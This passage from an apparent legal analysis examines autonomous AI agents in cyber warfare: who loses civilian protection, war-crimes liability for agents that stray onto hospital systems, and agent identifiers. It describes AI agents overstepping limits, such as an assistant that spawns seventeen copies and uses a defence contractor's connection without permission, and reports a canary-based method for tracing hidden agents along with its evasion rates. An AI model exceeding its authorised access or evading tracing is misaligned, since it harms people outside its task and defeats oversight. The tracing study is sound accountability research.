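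The United States has dissented most openly from the guidance. The *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) states that the country has not accepted "significant parts" of it as customary law. The manual lists factors to consider together, such as the military value of the act, the threat it poses and whether soldiers traditionally do such work. It also quotes a State Department lawyer who says that the act need not cause the harm in a single step. Britain's position, in the Cyber Policy Portal, is that civilians become legitimate targets to the extent that their cyber operations amount to attacks. Under that position, whether a civilian who disables a system can be targeted depends on whether disabling a system is an attack, which is disputed.

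### The IT Army of Ukraine

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly called for volunteers to join an "IT Army". Its Telegram channel had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks, according to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026), which relies on a 2022 study. Probably far fewer people took part, since anyone could subscribe and only watch.

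The organisation had two parts. In the first, administrators of the public channel posted targets two or three times a week, and volunteers attacked them with tools from a code-sharing site. Most of these attacks flooded websites with traffic until they stopped responding. The second was an in-house team with likely links to Ukraine's defence and intelligence services. The targets included Russian banks, online pharmacies, food delivery companies and the Moscow Stock Exchange. The group describes its mission as helping Ukraine win by "crippling aggressor economies".

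Under the ICRC's criteria, many of these volunteers probably kept their protection from attack, because blocking a pharmacy's website rarely kills anyone or impedes an army. A volunteer who disrupted Russian military logistics would have lost that protection, even though the logistics were a lawful target and the pharmacy was not. Rodenhäuser, a legal adviser at the ICRC, accepts that this may seem surprising. The outcomes differ because the criteria identify when military force against a civilian is justified, not how wrongful the civilian's conduct was.

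There have been similar cases outside Ukraine. The pro-Russian group Killnet reportedly attacked hospital websites in Ukraine and allied countries. *Non-State Cyber Actors in the 12-Day War* (Corn, 2025) describes hackers linked to both sides in the war between Israel and Iran.

In October 2023 the ICRC published eight rules for civilian hackers, after warning of a "worrying trend" (ICRC 2023) of civilians joining wars by digital means. The rules tell hackers:

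1. not to direct cyberattacks at civilian objects
2. not to use tools that spread automatically and damage military and civilian objects indiscriminately
3. to do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians when attacking a military target
4. not to conduct any cyber operation against medical or humanitarian facilities
5. not to attack objects that people need to survive or that can release dangerous forces
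6. not to threaten violence in order to spread terror among civilians
7. not to incite others to break IHL
8. to obey these rules even if the enemy does not.

The ICRC drew all eight of its rules for civilian hackers from existing law. A volunteer who starts an agent that somebody else built may find the second and third rules hardest to follow, because she may not know whether the agent copies itself or what it will do on the way to its target.

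### When the person only sets a goal

Saito and colleagues argue that autonomous agents break the test of direct causation. They assume that the other two criteria are met and compare three ways in which a volunteer might use AI:

- She asks a language model to draft a script for flooding a Russian military website, edits the result and runs it herself.
- She uses an agent that finds weaknesses and proposes each step, but it acts only after she approves.
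- She gives a group of agents a goal, such as exploiting weaknesses in a Russian military logistics company's network. She then launches them and walks away, and they work for hours or days.

The cases of the script and the step-by-step approvals fit the existing test, because the volunteer makes the decisions that cause the harm. When she only sets a goal, Saito and colleagues think neither way of showing direct causation works. The harm is many steps from the launch, since the agents choose which weaknesses to exploit, write the code and adapt to the defences after she has left. She is also not an integral part of a coordinated operation, because that idea was designed for several people with planned roles and she is the only person involved. The operation is also not yet concrete when she acts, because the agents work out its content later.

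By default, the volunteer would then count as an indirect participant, like a weapons researcher or a financier, and would keep her protection. Saito and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose, since she deliberately sent software against a military target.

They propose a scale for how much a person fixes in advance. The examples here apply it to the rail case:

| Level | What the person fixes | Example instruction |
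|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and every step | Carry out this exact plan against this server at 2 a.m. |
| 2 | Target and type of method | Disable this server by this kind of method |
| 3 | Target | Disable this server |
| 4 | A group of possible targets | Disable scheduling servers in the railway's account |
| 5 | Only an objective | Stop State B's army from moving by rail |

In their view the existing test works at levels 1 and 2, becomes contested at levels 3 and 4, and fails at level 5. They place the volunteer who only sets a goal at level 5. But she named a particular company's network, which looks more like level 4 on their scale, so the problem may affect fewer cases than they suggest.

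Saito and colleagues find that no existing tool for overseeing AI records this level. Capability tests measure what a model can do, watermarks show which model produced an output, and access records show who used how much computing power. They propose that cloud platforms log the level at each launch, but concede that these logs would miss volunteers who run agents on their own computers, and that a user could disguise an open goal by splitting it into narrow instructions.

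The gap is smaller when a supplier keeps the instructions themselves, because an investigator could later work out the level from them. But State B's soldiers would probably not have the instructions in time to decide whether to attack a volunteer.

### Is launching an agent like laying a mine?

The ICRC's guidance treats mines, booby traps, timed devices and computer network attacks as direct causation, regardless of delay or distance. A person who lays a mine does not choose its victim. Saito and colleagues reply that this person has still fixed the rule by which the mine explodes, whereas an agent works out its own plan. They distinguish an agent from a self-spreading worm on the same basis, but acknowledge that the guidance does not sort its examples this way.

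One of those examples counts against them. A civilian who loads bombs onto an aircraft for an attack on military objectives takes a direct part in hostilities, even if the attack is a day away and the target "will be selected only during the operation". The comparison is imperfect because a human pilot will presumably choose the target. But the example shows that an operation can be concrete enough before anyone has picked the target. The guidance excludes preparation for a general campaign of unspecified operations.

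The comparison with weapons production is also weak, because someone else must decide to fire a shell after the factory makes it, while the volunteer's agents can cause harm without a decision by anyone else. Counting each of the software's choices as a separate causal step would treat the agents as independent actors, but the better view in the law of state responsibility is that they are tools of whoever uses them.

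Launching an agent against a military target should therefore count as direct participation at levels 1 to 4, and usually at level 5 if the objective is military harm. A vague goal makes the threshold of harm harder to meet. If a volunteer tells an agent to "help State A win", the agent might disable a railway or merely write thousands of social media posts, and State B would struggle to show that her act was likely to cause military harm. The American approach probably leads to a similar result more easily, since it does not require a single causal step.

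### When participation begins and ends

Suppose a volunteer's copy runs for three weeks, and she spends 20 minutes each evening reading its results and sending new instructions. If only her own activity counts, she takes part for about seven hours, plus the time she spent preparing and launching the copy. If she takes part for as long as the copy runs, State B may attack her at any time during those 504 hours, including while she is asleep or at work.

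For network attacks that require no travel, the guidance limits participation to the immediate execution of the act and any preparation integral to it. It does not specify whether execution ends when the person stops or when the software does. The earlier mine example suggests that it ends when the person stops, because someone who lays a mine and goes home regains protection even though the mine may stay dangerous for years.

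*International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) reports general agreement that a civilian may lose protection from attack on starting a delayed operation. It adds that many experts would limit the loss to the time when she controls the deployment or its effects. If the mere ability to intervene counted as control, this limit could perversely favour civilians who give up control. A volunteer who kept an off switch for three weeks would be a lawful target for that whole time, while one who released an agent that nobody could stop would regain protection within minutes.

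It would be better to count only the time when she exercises control. This also makes military sense, because killing a volunteer who has walked away would not stop her copy of the agent, but disabling the computer it runs on would. That computer may itself be a military objective.

The volunteer would then lose and regain protection every evening. The ICRC defends this "revolving door" because it prevents attacks on civilians who pose no military threat at the time. The Department of Defense does not accept it for people who have not permanently stopped taking part. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts could not agree whether repeated cyber operations amount to continuous participation. Saito and colleagues think neither answer works for agents, because the software generates the acts. But the volunteer's evening sessions are human acts with a beginning and an end.

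State B would seldom know who she was or when she was at her keyboard, since an internet address may lead to a flat where four people live. In case of doubt, AP I requires State B to presume that a person is a civilian, and guidance and practice extend this presumption to doubt about whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* explains that the United States has moved closer to the treaty on this point. Its forces may not attack a person presumed to be a civilian unless the available information, assessed in good faith, indicates direct participation. Even when State B is sure, the ICRC urges it to consider whether a cyber operation could be used instead of a bomb.

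### Volunteers, engineers and suppliers in the rail example

A volunteer who launches a copy against the scheduling servers probably takes a direct part in hostilities, because disrupting troop trains is military harm and she acts in support of State A. A volunteer who has only installed the software does not take a direct part. Greipl and colleagues take this view of apps that support hacking groups, whatever the app does in the background, because the test is how a person uses it. According to Rodenhäuser, lending a computer to a network for unspecified operations is not enough either, though adding computing power to a particular operation against a military target could be. Someone whose computer runs a copy launched by outsiders without her knowledge stays protected.

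Age does not change the result. A 14-year-old who launches a copy could lose protection from attack just as an adult could. This is one reason State A must do everything feasible to keep children under 15 from taking part.

Most of the volunteers live outside the war zone. Even if a volunteer in neutral State C has lost her protection under IHL, the UN Charter still strictly limits State B's right to use force there. A missile strike on her home could be illegal for that reason alone.

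If the volunteers became an organised group under a command responsible to State A, they would be combatants, and State B could attack them at any time. People who coordinate only through an open online channel are unlikely to meet that standard. The American manual takes a broad view of membership in non-state armed groups, and a post from the Reiss Center on Law and Security at New York University warns that this may expose people to attack even if they have only weak links to a group's military operations.

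Whether the contractor's engineers were participating directly depends mainly on how closely their work was connected with this attack. Greipl and colleagues compare making and selling cyber tools with making and selling munitions, which is not direct participation. But Rodenhäuser thinks the answer could be different for someone who develops malware to exploit a specific weakness in an enemy's system. An engineer who built a general-purpose agent last year is therefore protected. One who tailored it to State B's scheduling software for this operation may not be, and one who sat beside the officer that night and fixed failing instances was almost certainly participating directly.

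The engineers would have less legal protection under the American approach. As an example of work of great military value, the manual quotes a 1989 legal memorandum arguing that civilians on the wartime atomic bomb project could lawfully be attacked because their contribution was so important. The experts whom the ICRC consulted generally regarded weapons scientists as protected, although some doubted this in such extreme cases.

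The model supplier's staff are further from the fighting. Training a commercial model, selling it and keeping the service running are general support, even if State A could not have mounted the operation without them. An employee who changed the model during the night to help the instances get past State B's defences would be much closer to direct participation. Greipl and colleagues say that defending military networks against cyber operations could also amount to direct participation, but that sharing threat intelligence to protect civilian systems does not.

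If the supplier's data centre became a military objective, the staff inside would not become lawful targets as a result. The guidance says the same of a civilian who drives an ammunition truck far from the front. The enemy may attack the truck but must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm.

### Losing protection is not a finding of guilt

The ICRC's guidance describes loss of protection as a consequence of military necessity and not as a punishment. IHL does not prohibit adult civilians from taking part in hostilities, so a volunteer can become a lawful target without breaking IHL. She can also break it without becoming a target. Domestic criminal law is separate again, as these cases show, assuming that the scheduling servers are a lawful target and that the attackers took the required precautions:

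| Person | May State B attack her? | Did she break IHL? | May State B prosecute her for hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's officer, who disables the scheduling servers | Yes, at any time | No | No |
| A volunteer who disables the same servers | Yes, while she takes part | No | Yes |
| A volunteer who blocks a civilian pharmacy's website | Probably not | Probably | Yes |

Combatants have immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war and civilians do not, so State B could prosecute the volunteer but not the officer for disabling the same servers. Some armed forces have therefore argued for bringing volunteer hackers into their ranks. A volunteer who joined State A's cyber command would no longer risk prison in State B for disabling a military server, but State B could then attack her at any time, even when her agents were not running.

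## Which individuals can be held criminally responsible?

State A's officer is immune from prosecution only for lawful acts of war. If the attack that reached the hospital was a war crime and State B captured her, State B could put her on trial. The International Criminal Court (ICC) might also have jurisdiction, for example if State B had joined the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the court.

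To convict the officer of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to prove that she had a guilty mind as well as that her release brought down the hospital's records. The law requires a guilty mind because a conviction can mean decades in prison, and criminal law generally reserves such punishment for people who chose to do wrong. The requirement also protects soldiers who take proper care and still hit the wrong target. It is hard to meet with agents because the officer may never have thought about the server that her instance attacked.

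### Intent, knowledge and "wilfully"

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) says that ICC judges in *Katanga* (2014) took those words to mean virtual certainty. For the crime of attacking civilians or civilian objects, the accused must have deliberately launched an attack on a target she knew to be civilian. The crime is complete even if the attack hurts nobody.

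Additional Protocol I has a wider mental element but requires actual harm. Under Article 85, making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary, "wilfully" includes recklessness, meaning that a person accepts a possible result without being certain it will happen. Ordinary carelessness does not qualify. The Yugoslavia tribunal followed this reading in *Galić*.

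Consider an officer who knows that her agents sometimes stray. Suppose tests have shown that one instance in 500 attacks a civilian server by mistake, and that these errors are independent:

| Instances released | Chance of at least one attack on a civilian server |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 3.9% |
| 200 | 33% |
| 2,000 | 98% |

On the wider reading of "wilfully", an officer who released 200 instances could be guilty if she accepted this risk and people died as a result. She would probably not meet the Article 30 test, because she was far from certain. If she released 2,000 instances, she would be close to virtual certainty, and Jain doubts that courts can draw a firm line between 95 and 100 percent.

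Even then, she could reply that she sent every instance against military servers and knew only that a few would go wrong somewhere. On the usual view, an artillery officer who knows that some shells will fall wide does not direct an attack at the houses they hit. In *Ntaganda* (2019), ICC judges described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack", and here the software selected the target. A prosecutor can also rely on the numbers only if the errors are independent. If all the instances share a fault that has a 0.2 percent chance of appearing, the officer is never close to certain that it will appear, however many instances she releases.

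A charge of launching a disproportionate attack may fit the facts better, because the officer can commit that crime while aiming at a military server. But she must know that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive", a stricter standard than "excessive" in AP I. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which help its judges interpret the Statute, add that the accused must have made this value judgement herself. An officer who honestly thought the harm acceptable might therefore be acquitted, though the judges need not accept her claim that she did.

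### The responsibility gap

A soldier who releases software in order to attack civilians is guilty, and one who has no reason to doubt the software deserves no blame. Jain concentrates on the soldier who has reason to doubt it, is not certain that it will attack civilians, and releases it anyway. The argument that autonomous software leaves a "responsibility gap" runs as follows:

1. Only a human being can commit a war crime under the Rome Statute. Companies and AI applications cannot, as Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem point out in *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (2026).
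2. To convict someone of attacking civilians, the ICC needs proof of intent and knowledge.
3. When an agent chooses the target, the last human decision is the decision to release it.
4. Someone who releases an agent with doubts, but without virtual certainty, is at most reckless about the attack that follows.
5. The agent has no guilty mind that could make up for the one its user lacks.
6. An agent may therefore carry out an attack that would have been a war crime if a soldier had chosen the target, and nobody is guilty of it.

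Jain sees the same problem when a person makes the final decision based on software's advice. The prosecutor must then show that relying on the advice was culpable, and trusting a program carelessly does not amount to intent.

Premise 2 is true of the ICC but not of every court. Premise 3 leaves out what happens after the release. If the officer sees that an instance is shutting down the hospital's system and tells it to continue, she has made another decision, this time with full knowledge. If she sees it and does nothing, the case is harder, because it is unsettled how far the Rome Statute punishes failures to act that its rules on command responsibility don't cover.

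### Narrowing the gap or filling it

Jain argues that the gap is smaller in practice than in theory. Prosecutors seldom have a confession, so judges infer intent from the accused's conduct and the circumstances. After a shell hit Sarajevo's Markale market on 5 February 1994, the Yugoslavia tribunal worked out where it had come from, found no military target nearby and concluded that the attack on civilians was intentional or reckless. An agent's test results, its known limits and the precautions its deployer took or skipped could support a similar inference. If any reasonable commander would have known that the agent was virtually certain to hit civilians, judges may presume that the officer who released it knew too, unless she gives them reason to doubt it. Jain adds that the ICC accepts only sufficiently grave cases, which are the most likely to involve such flagrant conduct.

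This works against an officer who lies about what she knew, but not against one who was unsure. Jain concedes that the Yugoslavia tribunal's findings are weaker authority for the ICC because that tribunal accepted recklessness. Jain treats the "virtual certainty" test in *Katanga* as a step towards judging people by what they must have known. That seems to go further than the judgment does, because the passage describes how certain the accused herself must be. Judges may infer knowledge from evidence, but they still have to find that the accused had it.

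Others think recklessness should be enough. In *Lubanga* (2007), an ICC chamber read Article 30 to include accepting a risk, but later chambers rejected that reading. Under the strict test, an officer who never tests her agents perversely has less reason to fear prosecution than one who tests them carefully and learns their error rate. But nearly every attack carries some risk to civilians, so a low threshold would turn ordinary soldiers into criminals. A sensible rule would punish only someone who knew of a substantial risk and had no good reason to take it. That would cover an officer who released agents into the hospital's cloud with a known fault that a day's work would have fixed.

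In 2016, Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed "war torts", named after tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm whether or not it was a crime. As Malik and colleagues summarise the proposal, it addresses the gap by holding states responsible instead of individuals. Compensation would help the hospital restore its systems, and the risk of owing it would give states a reason to pay for better testing. But State A is already responsible if its forces' instances broke IHL. The most useful addition would be a place to bring a claim, because states usually have immunity in one another's courts.

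Jain also thinks that state responsibility is more appropriate for the remaining cases, since most will probably result from poor training, faulty software or an army's misreading of the law. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had misidentified the building. The committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought it wrong to hold the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible, and the United States paid compensation. Relying on state responsibility alone seems right for a single mistake, but it would be harder to defend if the same planners had kept using the faulty method after learning of the error.

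### Can an agent be a subordinate?

Article 28 of the Rome Statute also makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if the crimes resulted from her failure to control those forces properly. She must have known, or "should have known", that they were committing the crimes or about to do so. She must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or bring the culprits to justice. Civilian superiors are responsible only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

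Some scholars, including Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias in Liivoja and Väljataga's collection, have turned to command responsibility to deal with autonomous cyber weapons. The analogy has some appeal because an agent, like a soldier, receives orders and has some freedom in carrying them out, and a commander can often stop it. But Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires the subordinates to have committed crimes, which software can't do, and a commander can't refer a program for prosecution.

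Under the Statute as it stands, an agent is not a subordinate. The people who configure and supervise it are, so the officer could be responsible for the crime of an operator who deliberately aimed an instance at the hospital. If the operator was only careless, there is usually no crime for which the officer could be responsible as a commander, and the same gap in responsibility exists at the operator's level.

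If a human committed the crime, the court must decide how much the commander had to know. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute used the words "knew or had reason to know". In the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, the trial judges read this as "should have known". The Appeals Chamber disagreed in 2004, rejecting negligence as a basis for guilt and requiring that the commander had information available that put him on notice of his subordinates' crimes.

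Malik and colleagues attach to this ruling the judges' statement that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice", but that statement comes from a different part of the judgment, about ordering a crime. There the judges required a person giving an order to be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone would commit a crime in carrying it out. They reasoned that a lower standard would make every commander who gave an order a potential criminal, since violations are always possible. This part of the judgment is the closer comparison for an officer who tells her operators to release agents, and it suggests that knowing about a very rare error would not make her guilty.

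The "should have known" standard in Article 28 is broader than the one in *Blaškić*. In *Bemba* (2009), ICC pre-trial judges held that it requires commanders to take active steps to find out what their forces are doing. An officer who never asks for reports would therefore be in a weaker position before the ICC than before the Yugoslavia tribunal. Even so, the standard is met only if she should have known about crimes by people, not merely that the software was unreliable.

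### Test results and earlier incidents

Suppose the officer reads on Tuesday morning that two of Monday night's instances disabled a clinic's servers, and she releases the same version that evening. She can no longer call such harm unforeseeable. If patients die, a court that accepts recklessness could easily find that she knowingly took the risk. At the ICC, one report would not prove that she was virtually certain of another mistake, unless it also showed that the fault recurs whenever an instance encounters that kind of server. After a week of similar reports, judges would find it hard to believe that she did not expect another mistake.

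The cause of the error also matters. If the report shows that an operator deliberately directed the instances against the clinic, it gives the commander notice of a crime, and she must act even under the stricter *Blaškić* standard. If it shows only a software fault, it is evidence for judging her own next decision.

Tests that found no faults help a commander's defence if the test network resembled the real one. Jordan Murphy, in a comment on the ICC Forum, expects commanders to defend themselves by blaming rogue software or an unforeseeable deviation from the plan. Dated test reports, with a record of who read them, would help a court decide whether that defence was true.

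### The ICC prosecutor's policy

The ICC prosecutor's office issued its policy on cyber-enabled crimes on 3 December 2025, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The policy creates no new crimes and does not bind the judges, but it indicates what kinds of case the office would bring. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* reports that no publicly known ICC case focused on these crimes at the time. Wilmshurst and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that the office was investigating cyberattacks in Ukraine as possible war crimes.

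The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute*, released for consultation in March 2025, treats a cyber operation as an attack if its actual or potential effects, direct or indirect, include death, injury or physical damage. The office takes no position on operations that only disable systems, or on whether data is an object. But it suggests another charge that does not require an attack: destroying an enemy's property without military necessity. The office thinks data can count as property, so this may be the simplest charge if an instance wiped the hospital's records. The prosecutor would still have to prove intent and knowledge.

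The draft also partly addresses the responsibility gap. The office considers that indiscriminate attacks may amount to intentional attacks on civilians, for example when someone deliberately uses a destructive worm that spreads indiscriminately through many kinds of computer. An officer who removed the cap on her agents' copying might face this charge even if she hoped they would find the railway's servers.

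The draft has only one paragraph on AI. It describes a range from AI as a mere tool to a future system that might have sentience or even personhood, with autonomous tools whose effects nobody intended or foresaw in between. The office would apply the usual principles to these autonomous tools, especially Articles 30 and 32. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt only if it means that the person lacked the required mental element. Carpenter found this approach inadequate, according to the NUS Centre for International Law. The court's bar association, the ICCBA, asked the office to explain how the rules on accomplices and commanders apply to semi-autonomous or opaque systems. In the final policy, the office recognises a need to understand how autonomous AI affects responsibility, according to ASIL. This suggests that the office has not yet settled the matter.

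### Developers and contractors as accomplices

In its final policy on cyber crimes, the ICC prosecutor's office states that it is "prepared to investigate and prosecute both the perpetrators and the facilitators" (quoted in GMA Integrated News, *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*). Facilitators could include engineers and suppliers who never give a military order. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* advises companies that provide armed forces with cloud storage or AI tools to consider the risk of complicity.

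The mental element gives most such people strong protection. Under Article 25(3)(c), someone who aids a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Article 25(3)(d), on crimes by a group with a common purpose, can be easier to satisfy, because it also covers a person who intentionally contributes while knowing the group intends to commit the crime. The prosecutor's office thinks this provision might be especially effective in cyber cases. A supplier's general awareness that armies sometimes break the law would not satisfy either provision.

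Courts have convicted suppliers before. In the *Zyklon B* case of 1946, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, and his deputy, because they knew the SS was using it to kill people. It acquitted the firm's gas technician, Joachim Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had advised that knowledge alone would not make Drosihn guilty if he had no power to influence or prevent the deliveries. A junior engineer at an AI company could more easily argue that they lacked such power than its chief executive could.

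A person can be an accomplice only if there is a crime to assist. If the officer was only careless and committed no crime, the engineer who supplied her software cannot be her accomplice, and others who contributed may also escape liability. An engineer who knew something the officer did not could still be liable, because Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent.

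### The commander, the operator, the contractor and the developer

In the rail example, a prosecutor would first have to prove that the instance in the hospital's records came from State A's release. Jain explains that proof beyond reasonable doubt means ruling out every reasonable alternative, though commentators often describe it as 90 to 95 percent certainty. An obvious alternative here is that the instance was a volunteer's identical copy, running on the same night. The ICC might also consider the case not grave enough unless patients died, so a trial in a national court is more likely.

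The officer who commanded the operation chose a military target and excluded every system outside the railway's account. If realistic tests gave her good reason to trust those limits, she is not guilty of a war crime. If she knew that the release was almost certain to disrupt the hospital, the best charge would be a disproportionate attack. That charge would probably fail if doctors lost access to old files for an hour, but it would be much stronger if she knew that patients in intensive care were likely to die. The case against her would be strongest if she had ordered the instances to disable the whole cloud even though they could have targeted only the railway's servers. The prosecutor's office considers it potentially indiscriminate to treat separable military and civilian systems as one target.

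An operator who started the instances as instructed and saw nothing wrong is even less culpable. He is more culpable if he watches an instance enter the hospital's system and tells it to continue, because he then knows what the target is. A superior's order to continue would not excuse him if it was manifestly unlawful, as an order to attack a hospital normally is. If he removed the limits to save time, he was reckless, which might be enough for criminal responsibility under AP I if people died, but probably not at the ICC. The officer could be responsible for a deliberate crime by the operator even if she did not approve it, for example if she learned that he was about to attack the hospital and did nothing to stop him.

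The contractor's engineers adapted the model for a lawful purpose, disabling military servers. If they concealed a fault to keep the contract, State A could sue the firm and perhaps prosecute the engineers for fraud. Concealing a fault for money would not show that they meant to attack a hospital, so they would be guilty of a war crime at the ICC only if they were virtually certain that the attack would result. An engineer who secretly added the hospital to the target list would be guilty of attacking it through an unwitting officer. If the firm's own staff ran the instances, a court would judge those staff as it would the operator, and their manager could be responsible as a civilian superior for crimes they committed.

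The developers who trained the commercial model had the least direct connection to the crime. They made a general-purpose product and may not have known that State A would use it in this war. Warnings that the model sometimes ignores its limits would not make the developers accomplices, but might expose the company to civil claims. An employee who helped State A's operators during the night, knowing that they meant to disable the hospital, could be an accomplice. The ICC could not try the company itself, but some national courts can prosecute companies.

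A volunteer can commit a war crime too, because the prohibition on attacking hospitals also binds civilians when they act in connection with the war. If she named the hospital as her copy's target, her intent is plain. If the copy strayed there on its way to the railway's servers, a war crimes prosecutor would have the same difficulty proving intent as with the officer. State B could still charge the volunteer with hacking, because it would only have to prove that she meant to break into the railway's computers.

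## Would identifiers for agents show who is responsible?

An agent identifier is a verifiable label that links an instance to the party responsible for it. If every instance in State B's cloud had carried one, a prosecutor might have found it easier to rule out that a volunteer's identical copy had reached the hospital's records. Companies are starting to use such labels for agents that buy goods or write code. The labels are less useful in war, because an army that secretly breaks into a network does not want to be identified.

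### How an identifier works

Identifiers rely on digital signatures. A signer keeps one number secret, the private key, and publishes a matching one, the public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since.

Suppose State B's hospital hires a software company to run an agent that orders drugs from a wholesaler:

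1. The company starts an instance, which creates its own pair of keys. The company then signs a credential, a short document containing the instance's public key, its task, a spending limit and an expiry time.
2. The hospital signs a credential authorising the company to order for it, and the health ministry signs one confirming that the hospital is genuine. The signatures now link the instance to its deployer, the company, and to the hospital it acts for.
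3. The wholesaler's system checks each signature and limit. It also sends the instance a random number to sign, since an impostor could have copied the credential but could not sign without the private key.
4. Both sides log the order, the credential and the time.
5. If the company learns that someone has stolen the key, it revokes the credential by adding it to a public list that the wholesaler checks. Many systems also use credentials that expire within hours, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless.

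The idea of such identifiers for AI agents dates from about 2024. In *IDs for AI Systems*, published that year, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that each instance, even a single chat session, should have an identifier linked to information such as its safety certificates and whom to contact to shut it down. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues worked out the chain of authority in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, building on OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to something such as a calendar without sharing their password.

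Standards bodies have since taken up the work. In February 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including standards for their identity. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community that writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a group working on credentials that identify software while it is running. *Law at the Speed of AI* says these tools are maturing quickly, as are the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which connects agents to one another. But no single identifier is yet issued or accepted by every system.

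These protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the authority to do so. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent registry that would tie each AI system to an identified legal person. That could work within one country, but State B would be unlikely to rely on State A's registry, and a secret military agent would probably not be in it.

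### What counts as one agent?

A registry also needs a rule for what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the change. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen, and the outside model and agents make the number even less clear.

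Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification. Thin identification connects each action to a human who can be held responsible for it. Thick identification sorts the software into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish a unit directly. They think the law needs both, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews, and a penalty deters an agent only if it is applied to the right one.

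One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The owner would give a digital certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions down to other agents. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. Copies of an AI could then split and merge freely, because a court would only need to know whose certificate an action carried.

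Thick identity is supposed to emerge from competition. An A-corp's agents need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so its managers have reason to share control only with agents that share their goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly would run out of resources and disappear. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on real A-corps.

The thin half of the proposal also applies in war, but the thick half mostly does not. Instances that run for one night on a military budget have no assets of their own to lose, and the law of armed conflict places its duties on states and people. If State A set up an A-corp to run its attack, the usual rules of attribution would still apply to the people who controlled it.

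Under the law of armed conflict, how many agents to count depends on the purpose of the count. Suppose each of State A's 2,000 instances starts one copy, and 500 of the resulting 4,000 then pass their notes to others and stop. An officer who wants to halt the operation has to reach the 3,500 instances still running. A lawyer assessing proportionality would normally consider one release, and a court deciding attribution would look for one deployer. Each copy still needs its own key, because instances that share a key look the same in a log, and nobody can revoke one instance's access without revoking access for all of them.

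### Tracing an agent whose owner does not cooperate

An identifier helps only if the deployer attaches it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace agents that carry none. It cites the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, and OpenAI noticed a problem in one of its own tests, but the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

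Their method bridges that gap with a "canary", distinctive content that an authorised investigator plants where the agent will read it. If the agent runs on a supplier's hosted model, the canary passes into the supplier's logs. The investigator then gives the supplier the canary and a narrow time window. The supplier searches the sessions active in that window and ranks the matches, each of which is tied to an account.

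An unusual reference code works well as a canary if the owner is not trying to hide. An owner who is hiding can destroy the code by putting a filter in front of the model that rewrites everything the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues counter such owners by using properties of meaning and style, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. The investigator secretly picks several properties from a long list and works them into the content. A session matches if software at the supplier detects enough of them.

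Chocron and colleagues tested this on computer-generated conversations, on real web pages and on an agent attempting fifteen hacking exercises. With five hidden properties per session, the supplier correctly matched these shares of the marked sessions:

| Setting | No evasion | Owner rephrases everything | Owner knows the full list and rewrites every property found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
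|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The properties survive best in web pages, probably because a page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text, while a short conversation shows each property only once or twice. An owner could also discard every session that shows too many of the listed properties, but in stricter versions of the test, this removed 84 percent of ordinary conversations and 43 percent of ordinary hacking sessions. Rewriting also reduced the hacking agent's success rate, from 39 to 17 percent in separate runs with six hidden properties.

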